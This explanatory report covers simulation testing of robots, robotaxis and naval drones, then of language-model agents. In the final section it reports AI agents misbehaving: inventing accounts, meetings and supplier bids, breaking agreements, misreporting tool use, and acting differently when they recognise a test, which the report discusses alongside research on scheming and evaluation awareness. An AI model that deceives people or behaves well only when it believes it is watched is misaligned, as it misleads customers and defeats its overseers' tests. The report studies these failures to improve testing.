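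Luo and colleagues also show how the benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated results in the pairs. With the best weight:

variance = variance from physical runs alone × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 − ρ², so n physical runs can never be worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) physical runs, however many simulated runs a team adds.

| Correlation between paired results | Most that 100 physical runs can be worth |
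|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.59 (the example above) | 154 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

Kadian and colleagues measured a different correlation. They compared average scores across nine policies, whereas this formula uses individual results for one system. A simulator could rank every policy correctly and still not help here if it couldn't predict which scenarios a particular policy would fail.

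Badithela and colleagues tested the unweighted method on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used about 120 real objects and more than 2,100 simulated ones, with 60 paired objects or placements at a time, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The method reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 25% for one policy, whose paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% for another, with a correlation of 0.59.

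They then repeated the second test without one of its four starting positions, which had been difficult in both simulation and reality. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation no longer helped. Apparently, most of its value had come from showing that this position was harder than the others.

Adding simulated runs also stopped helping after a while. In the test with all four positions, the researchers reused objects to reach 50,000 simulated runs, but the uncertainty had stopped shrinking by about 5,000. Improving the correlation helps more. To do this, they gave the real and simulated runs the same random seed, and replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs from slightly different starting positions. Luo and colleagues suggest training a program to predict the real result from the simulated one and details of the scenario. The team then has to set some pairs aside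 for training, so the prediction must improve enough to make up for losing them.

The statistical guarantee in the robot-arm study assumes that the paired tests and the extra simulations draw their objects from the same population, but most of the simulated objects came from an online collection. The researchers removed those with no real counterpart, which reduces the problem but doesn't make the two populations the same.

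Other researchers are adopting and extending the method. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies it to robot arms in simulated scenes made with Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from images as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) extend it in *X4Val* to data without matching pairs, such as logs from older software or another city. They train a neural network to predict the real result, using all the available data except some physical runs, and then use those runs to correct its predictions.

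*X4Val* reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so 100 physical runs would give as precise an estimate as about 162 without the method. After a software update, old test data can make the estimate for the new version more precise, but the correction still needs new physical runs of that version in the conditions where it will operate.

### What a few pairs cannot rule out

These methods estimate averages, and they are much less useful for failures that are too rare to appear in the pairs. Suppose a team runs 60 representative pairs and never sees the system pass in simulation and fail physically. If p is the true rate of such missed failures, the calculation used earlier for miles without a death gives its upper limit:

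(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.9%

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the missed-failure rate is below about 5%. The number of simulated runs doesn't appear in the calculation, so another million wouldn't lower this limit. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a missed failure, and to one in a million, about 3 million.

The estimator's standard error can fail to reflect this problem. Suppose the system fails in 100 of a million simulated runs and passes all 60 paired tests, both in simulation and physically. The correction is zero and the pairs show no variation, so the formula gives a failure rate of 0.01% with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, even though the real failure rate could be nearly 5%.

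Badithela and colleagues' intervals remain valid for small samples, so they would not produce this false precision. The team also tested the simpler intervals from Luo and colleagues' *Sim2Val*, treating one version of a simulator as "reality" so that they could check the answers. Those intervals appeared to contain the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare, extreme results and testing known failure modes require separate work.

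A team can do better if it has good reason to think missed failures occur only in certain scenarios. Suppose it believes they occur only when two machines pass close together, which happens in a tenth of scenarios. If 60 random pairs from that tenth show no missed failures, the limit for all scenarios falls to about 0.5%. But that figure holds only if the simulator misses no failures in the other nine-tenths, which these tests don't check. Badithela and colleagues suggest directing physical tests to the places where simulation and reality differ most, though they haven't yet tried it.

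### What driving researchers measure

In a 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues examined how researchers who test self-driving cars deal with the reality gap. On 4 May 2026, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work published in English since 2018 and found 4,195 publications. They removed 1,009 from outlets whose peer review they couldn't verify. Three reviewers divided the remaining 3,186 among themselves and selected 235.

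Most of the 235 studies propose ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. 103 (44%) only propose remedies, 56 (24%) only measure the gap, and 76 (32%) do both. Nearly all (222) describe some procedure for measuring the gap or checking a remedy, but 15 of the 103 that only propose remedies never properly test whether they work.

The researchers sorted the measurements into four families that roughly match the first three levels of agreement above. Sensor signals and perception are the most common, appearing in 107 studies, followed by the car's behaviour or trajectory (96), vehicle dynamics such as acceleration (37), and the safety outcomes mentioned earlier (34). Only 61 studies use measures from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four.

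This makes it hard to tell which differences matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a chain in which a sensor error may change the car's behaviour, which may change the verdict. A study that measures only the images can't show whether the later steps follow. Using several families doesn't prove the connection either, and the survey could not determine how many studies trace the whole chain. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend changing one source of error at a time, then several together, to see whether the effects grow or cancel out.

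Camera perception is the most common subject, with 56 studies, followed by the realism of surrounding traffic, with 50. Only three studies examine communication between vehicles or within their networks, and only two of the proposed remedies reproduce the timing of computing hardware. Delays of this kind caused the instability in the group of 16 robots, so the research is thinnest on one of the most important causes of emergent group failures.

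The survey leaves out unpublished industrial work, which may include many of the largest paired datasets. Its three reviewers agreed well when they independently classified ten trial studies, but in the main phase only one person usually screened each publication. The survey's counts measure how often researchers publish on a subject, not how well their methods work. Other teams will find it hard to check or combine the studies' results, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

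### When the behaviour is unfamiliar

Even a large set of paired tests can check a simulator only on the behaviour that occurs in them. If every policy in the LoCoBot study had avoided touching the walls, the sliding setting would have had no effect. Simulation and reality might have agreed almost perfectly until a policy touched a wall and revealed the error. A search for emergent behaviour is more likely to run into such errors, because it looks for situations that ordinary tests don't reach.

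This could happen with the robots that became unstable in a group of 16. If the simulator leaves out their message delay, the simulated and physical verdicts would agree in every paired test on groups of up to 15, giving a correction of zero. That correction would be completely wrong for 16 robots.

Trajectory data would have revealed the problem earlier. With 10 robots, the real group's swings take about three times as long to halve as the errors in the simulator, and with 15 they take about 40 times as long. A team that recorded only passes and failures would see no difference, but a team that plotted the settling times would see the simulator rapidly becoming less accurate as robots were added and would have good reason to distrust it for larger groups.

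Statistical methods for putting an error range around each prediction have the same limitation. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past errors to calculate a range that should contain a chosen share of future results. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that its standard guarantee applies on average, not to each case, and requires the new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the old ones. A behaviour that a search has just discovered is unlikely to meet that requirement. The researchers have a similar concern about simulators learned from driving recordings, since matching a recording doesn't show what would happen if the car left the recorded path.

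A team can still get partial evidence by testing the simulator on predictions slightly beyond the data used to build it. For example, it could adjust the simulator using groups of up to eight robots, record its predictions for groups of 10 and 12, and then run those groups physically. If the predictions hold, the team has some reason to trust the simulator for 14 robots, but much less reason to trust it for 40.

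Engineers can test the cause of a predicted failure separately. If two simulated robots jam in a doorway because their sides grip each other, engineers can press two real robots together and measure the friction. This is quicker and safer than recreating the whole encounter. It can't confirm the whole prediction, because parts of a simulation that are accurate separately may still combine wrongly, especially when their errors or timing are linked.

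Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as unresolved if a plausible simulator error could change a pass into a failure. Unresolved cases are also good candidates for the next physical tests. But the results may not stay valid, because retraining the policy, changing a sensor or updating the simulator can alter the gap between simulation and reality. Repeating every paired test after each change would be safest but is usually too expensive. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for experiments on how many tests a team can skip after an update, and how many important disagreements it would miss as a result.

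## What has testing before deployment missed?

Several autonomous machines have surprised their makers in service or late in live trials. Operators rarely publish what they simulated beforehand, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the cause was missing from the simulator, nobody ran the right scenario, or someone saw the problem and judged it unimportant. But the causes are often clear enough to work out what a simulator would have needed to include.

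### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of city documents that Fast Company examined, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

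Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm its choice, and the power cut made many cars ask at once. The requests backed up, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

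Asking for help is sensible for one car, but all the cars share the same workers. Suppose ten workers each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in all. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo says the confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, possibly because the workers could keep up with the requests.

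Waiting cars can also delay one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A worker who answers requests in order could clear a car while the one in front is still waiting. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. That may have cut some cars off from the staff, though Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation.

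To reproduce all this, a simulation would have needed hundreds of cars, a limited number of remote workers, heavy traffic and a power failure that hit many junctions together. A simulation of one car whose requests were answered instantly would have missed it. Realistic cameras and tyres were unnecessary, so a crude model might have been enough. Testers could then have checked the model's main assumption by sending the real staff a flood of practice requests.

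Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. The company said it had set the confirmation rules early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Koopman, the safety researcher, told Reuters that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

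### Horns in a car park

Waymo's cars had caused a less dangerous problem in San Francisco the year before. From 28 July 2024, cars in one of the company's car parks kept honking at one another, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The honking could last up to an hour at around 4 a.m. and kept residents of the flats next door awake.

Waymo had recently given its cars a function that sounds the horn when another car reverses too close. A company spokesperson, quoted in *Self-driving cars*, said this had worked well in the city, but that Waymo "didn’t quite anticipate" how often it would happen in its own car parks. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions. But many cars manoeuvring in a small space would have been enough to cause the honking, even if none reacted to another's horn, because the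 number of pairs that can get too close rises from 10 with 5 cars to 780 with 40.

A simple simulation of a full car park could probably have shown this, if every car ran the real software and someone counted the horn blasts. The new function would have passed a test that counted only collisions.

Waymo's first update didn't stop the honking. A neighbour, the software engineer Sophia Tung, had set up a livestream of the car park, and it recorded more honking early on the Saturday after the update. *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)* reports that Waymo then issued a second update. The company could have tested the first one overnight in the car park itself, at little cost.

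### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

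The cars already had a function to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. This is emergent behaviour within a single machine, because it came from the interaction between the new prediction method and an existing rule.

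This should have been much easier to simulate than the power cut, because it needed only one car and one bus. But the run had to continue until the bus retracted its signals, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. Testers also had to repeat the scenario with every release, even though nobody had changed the rule about priority vehicles.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and began installing a repair on 5 November, 44 days later. The company finished installing it on 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 police citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

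Cars kept passing school buses after the repair, sometimes for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo past it. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

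The November repair stopped the software from putting courtesy ahead of staying still, but a car could still act on a remote worker's wrong answer. A simulation could have shown this only if it included workers who make mistakes. Even rare mistakes add up in a large fleet. If the fleet sent workers 1,000 queries a week about buses and they answered 99.9% correctly, one answer a week would be wrong on average.

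On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

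### Fleets that stopped in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. The Express Tribune (2026) attributes the number to a traffic police officer. The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of cars hit from behind.

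The cause remains unclear. EVMagz reported that police suspected a "system failure" and that customer service staff had told local media about network problems. Baidu had not yet given an official explanation. In *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, Miller (2026) later blamed a cloud failure and wrote that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. The article was written for investors and is weak evidence for either claim.

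If all the cars did lose a central service, the cause differs from that of the San Francisco stoppages, because each car would have stopped even if it had been the only one on the road. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testers can look for it by disconnecting one simulated car, seeing where it stops, and then working out what happens if every car does the same. Driving while a central service is working doesn't show what the cars will do when it fails, however many kilometres they cover. Apollo Go's cars had driven over 140 million kilometres without a safety operator by October 2025, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

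After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures in San Francisco trapped some of Waymo's cars for so long that their batteries ran out, and the stopped cars became further obstacles in the road. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* puts it at dozens. A simulator that treats batteries as always full, a common shortcut, could not have shown this failure.

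Flooding has been a more ordinary problem. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, its cars stopped at flooded junctions in San Francisco and blocked them, and Waymo paused service there. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) does not establish whether the earlier update made the cars more likely to stop. If it did, a repair that protected each car would have made the fleet more likely to block traffic. Either way, testers would have needed a simulator with realistic water depths and other traffic trying to get past the stopped cars.

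### The Navy's drone boats

In July 2025, the US Navy tested drone boats off the California coast. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drove into its side and over its deck. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. According to the Reuters report carried by Taiwan News, a support boat had capsized while towing a drone boat in a separate test a few weeks earlier, throwing its captain into the water.

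People familiar with the incidents blamed both software failures and human error, including a communication breakdown between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software, according to gmt8press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025). These are unnamed sources, not a published investigation, so the causes can be only partly separated. The stall looks like an ordinary software fault, but the collision also happened because the second boat failed to avoid an obstacle and nobody stopped it in time. The communication breakdown may have come from an interaction between two programs that each worked correctly on its own, but the public accounts don't show which messages failed or whether the breakdown affected both incidents.

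A useful simulation would have combined both companies' software with the outside software and the operators' controls, and would have included lost messages and a boat that stopped without warning. Testing one company's boat in open water would not have been enough. These trials exposed the problems before the boats entered regular service, but they put a person in danger.

### The drone that attacked its operator

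One widely repeated story does not belong among these cases. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone supposedly killed its operator when told not to attack and, after training taught it not to kill the operator, destroyed the communications tower instead.

Hamilton later said that he had misspoken. The Air Force had never run the simulation, and the story was a thought experiment. It illustrates how a learned policy might exploit a badly chosen objective, as the agents in the hide-and-seek experiment exploited their simulator. But no simulated drone did this, so the story is not evidence that simulation finds such behaviour or that testing misses it.

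### Overloads, clashing rules and ordinary defects

The table separates the likely causes. Only some of the failures required several machines to affect one another.

| Case | Main type of cause | Did several autonomous machines have to interact? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut | Overload of a shared resource | Yes, through the queue for remote help and by blocking roads |
| Horns in the car park | A rule that suited streets but not a crowded depot | Yes |
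| School buses before the repair | Two functions of one car clashing | No |
| School bus on 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote worker | No |
| Wuhan stoppage | Possibly the loss of a shared service | Probably not, although stopped cars could block one another |
| 4 July gridlock | Closures, crowds and draining batteries | Not necessarily |
| Flooded roads | Ordinary limits in handling water | No |
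| Navy collision | Software fault and human error, perhaps with clashing programs | Yes, for the collision |

In the power cut, the Wuhan stoppage and the November floods, the cars stopped, which many tests would treat as safe. Stopping when unsure usually keeps a single car from crashing, but a hundred cars stopping together can block a city's ambulances. Testers therefore need to judge where the cars stop, how long they stay and what they obstruct, as well as whether they hit anything. They also need to check when stopped cars move off, because that is how the danger began in the school bus cases.

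Adding more machines to a simulation could have revealed the queue and the horns, but revealing the school bus fault would have required a longer scenario, and revealing the flood problem would have required a better model of water. A team with a limited budget would have to choose among these improvements without knowing which failure would occur.

### Why these records cannot give a detection rate

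It is tempting to conclude from a list like this that testing before deployment works badly. But to know how well it works, one also needs to know what it caught:

detection rate = behaviours caught before service / (behaviours caught before service + behaviours missed)

The detection rate of testing cannot be calculated from a public list of misses alone, because it also depends on how many behaviours the tests caught. A company with five known misses has a detection rate of 50% if its tests caught five other behaviours, and 99% if they caught 495. The OECD's incident monitor has this limitation. Its entries *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) and *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) record failures, but not the faults that earlier tests found and engineers repaired.

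The list of failures that testing missed is also incomplete, because some are much harder for the public to notice than horns outside people's bedrooms. Waymo found its first known school bus case through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The Austin bus in the January case had cameras that film passing cars, and a district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations. The Navy collision became public only after Reuters obtained videos of it.

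Calculating a failure rate in service also requires the number of times the situation arose. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that, according to Waymo's safety chief, the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. The recall report lists 12 citations over about seven weeks, which is one per 1,750 encounters if "thousands" means 3,000, or one per 5,250 if it means 9,000. Waymo also said it was confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and praised the Austin district for reportedly reducing human drivers' violations from more than 10,000 a year. Even that earlier, higher total wouldn't show that the cars do better, because human drivers also meet far more school buses. A fair comparison needs both rates, measured in the same places and in the same way.

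Developers could estimate how much their tests miss by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 unwanted behaviours, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's behaviours, so a rough estimate is that its 15 are half of all that exist. The total would then be 30, of which the teams have found 25 and missed 5. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all behaviours are equally easy to find. If both use a simulator in which remote workers answer instantly, neither will find the queue, and the estimate will be too low.

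## Does this testing work for AI agents that act through software?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly describes the current situation to a language model, such as Claude or GPT, and carries out the action the model chooses. It acts through tools, which are programs that do things like send email, search the web or run code. It can spend money, delete files or mislead customers, so developers test it in simulation too.

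These simulations imitate tools, websites, users and colleagues, often by using another language model. To test a shop's customer-service agent, for example, testers might write a small program that keeps the accounts and have a second model play a customer who wants a refund. This is closed-loop simulation, because the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one.

| Part of a robot simulation | Counterpart for a software agent | A typical error |
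|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How accounts, files and websites change after an action | A payment goes through but the balance stays the same |
| Sensors | Text, screenshots and replies from tools | Replies are always complete and tidy |
| Other actors | Users, suppliers, colleagues and other agents | Customers never haggle or lie |
| Timing and communications | Slow replies, failed requests and limits on how much text the model can take in | Every tool answers at once |

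A simulation of software can have far more accurate dynamics than a robot simulator. A coding agent can work on an exact copy of the real files, where most commands do what they would do in service. If a language model generates the result of each command instead, mistakes can build up, as they do in the video models described earlier. People are harder to imitate than files, which made a large difference when researchers gave agents a simulated business and then a real one.

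### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. A second agent stood in for the worker who fills the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

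The suppliers were fairly realistic. The agent found actual wholesalers with a real search engine and wrote to them, and GPT-4o composed their replies using information about each company. The customers were only a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chose a usual price, a usual level of sales and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The simulator then calculated each day's sales roughly like this, with some random variation:

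sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × relative difference from the usual price) × effects of the date, weather and product range

If a drink usually costs $2 and its price elasticity is −1.5, charging $2.50, or 25% more, cuts sales by 37.5%. These customers could buy less when the price rose, but they couldn't talk to the agent.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, counting unsold stock at cost. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet's net worth grew in only three of its five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing.

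Many of the failures began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An agent running another model, o3-mini, started typing out the names of its tools instead of using them and continued for about 1,300 messages.

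A full memory doesn't explain these collapses. Each agent could see only the most recent part of its history, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history exceeded that limit.

### The same job with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees ordered goods by messaging the agent on Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the fridge for a fee and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The shop therefore resembled a middle stage of robot testing, with real customers and goods but a simulated supplier.

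The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

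On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when someone corrected it. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. The episode ended after the agent wrote in its notes about an invented meeting, which it used to explain its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

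The two experiments used different models, instructions, tools and products, so they are not a strict paired test. The loss alone is weak evidence about the simulator, since two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs also failed to make a gain. The reasons for the loss are more informative, because real customers bargained with the agent and the simulated ones could not.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found the same weakness across seven real vending machines with more than 500 users. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. None of the machines made a meaningful profit. The table compares the simulated failures with those in real shops.

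| Failure | In Vending-Bench | In real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false information | The agent tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived | The agent gave customers a made-up payment account |
| Escalating alarm | The agent threatened a supplier over goods that had arrived, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second | A manager agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis when staff were slow to handle refunds |
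| Abandoning the business | The agent declared it closed or stopped using its tools | Not reported; staff could step in |
| Giving in to customers | Impossible, because customers couldn't speak | Discounts, free goods and absurdly cheap credit |

The escalating alarm is an example of a simulated failure that recurred outside simulation. Andon Labs observed that it grows as agents respond to their own messages and to one another's, which makes it a feedback loop. Reading the simulated transcripts would have given a developer some warning of it, but no information about haggling.

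The real shops also had a reality gap, because their customers mostly worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agent, which they did several times a day in some offices. Andon Labs accepts this loss of realism because it finds more faults this way.

### Later shops and later simulations

For the project's second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's December update, *Project Vend* (2025). It is hard to tell which change helped most, partly because employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Employees also found other weaknesses. The agent was ready to sign a contract on future onion prices, which a 1958 US law forbids, and tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum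 wage.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent that set targets and approved spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager granted about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The two agents sometimes wrote to each other all night, and their messages drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A second agent is therefore a much less useful check if it runs on the same model as the first.

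Andon Labs has since made the simulator messier. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reports an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in competition with other agents. But Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

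An agent's high score in one simulated business is weak evidence that it will do well in another. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and four out of five did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that real trials have also expanded to AI-run stores and cafés. An agent called Luna has managed a shop in San Francisco since 10 April 2026. Shop Association lists a lack of window displays and too many toilet seat covers among Luna's early mistakes. A simulated vending machine would not have tested window displays, because it has no shop window.

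### When an agent recognises the test

Opus 5 might treat real customers better or worse than simulated ones. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation. Such misconduct could be a false alarm, because the model might not treat real customers that way. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices because doing so was "probably against the rules". If it behaves well only because it expects the simulator to punish it, the test gives false confidence.

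Robots rarely pose this problem because their policies usually have no concept of a test, though they may exploit flaws in a simulator. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model, however, can reason about whether its situation looks artificial and what the testers want to see.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of real runs, but never in a run that it recognises as a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, then:

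measured failure rate = 5% × (1 − r)

If an agent misbehaves in 5% of tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 20% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 4%. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, developed with the safety organisation Apollo Research, for whether models pretend to be aligned with their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. During one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures come from alignment tests on a single run, so they don't apply to released models in general or to ordinary use. They also exclude any awareness the model didn't put into words.

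Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to suppress signs that it was aware of being tested. Stated awareness fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

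*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a newer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares how GPT-5.2 behaved in real use, in tests for scheming and in a simulation built from real conversations.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation built from real use | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
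| The model's reasoning shows awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The gap between 99.99% and 26.8% suggests that a model can often identify a test without mentioning it. The copy that classified the runs relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, so testers can remove some of these clues by writing more natural tests. The independent researcher Ivanov says he has made alignment tests indistinguishable from real use, though this is his own assessment.

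### Building tests from real conversations

The simulation in the table uses what people have already asked an older model to predict how a new one will behave:

1. Testers take a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model searches the replies for new kinds of misconduct and counts the known kinds.
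5. After release, testers repeat the same counts on real conversations with the new model.

The last step serves the same purpose as a paired test in robotics, on a much larger scale. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They looked at kinds of misconduct whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the 13 cases used to compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the prompts did so in 7.

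Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The simulation's predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of 20 kinds of misconduct, and were no more accurate on average. They did better where rates had really changed, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

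Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulator. The model and the kinds of request were the same, so most of the remaining difference came from the simulated surroundings, which caused most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

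This method has a serious limitation for emergent behaviour, because the new model writes only one reply and the user never responds. It is closer to playing recorded sensor data to a car than to closed-loop simulation. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they were estimating average rates in ordinary chats. The method would not show two shop agents escalating each other's behaviour overnight. It is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

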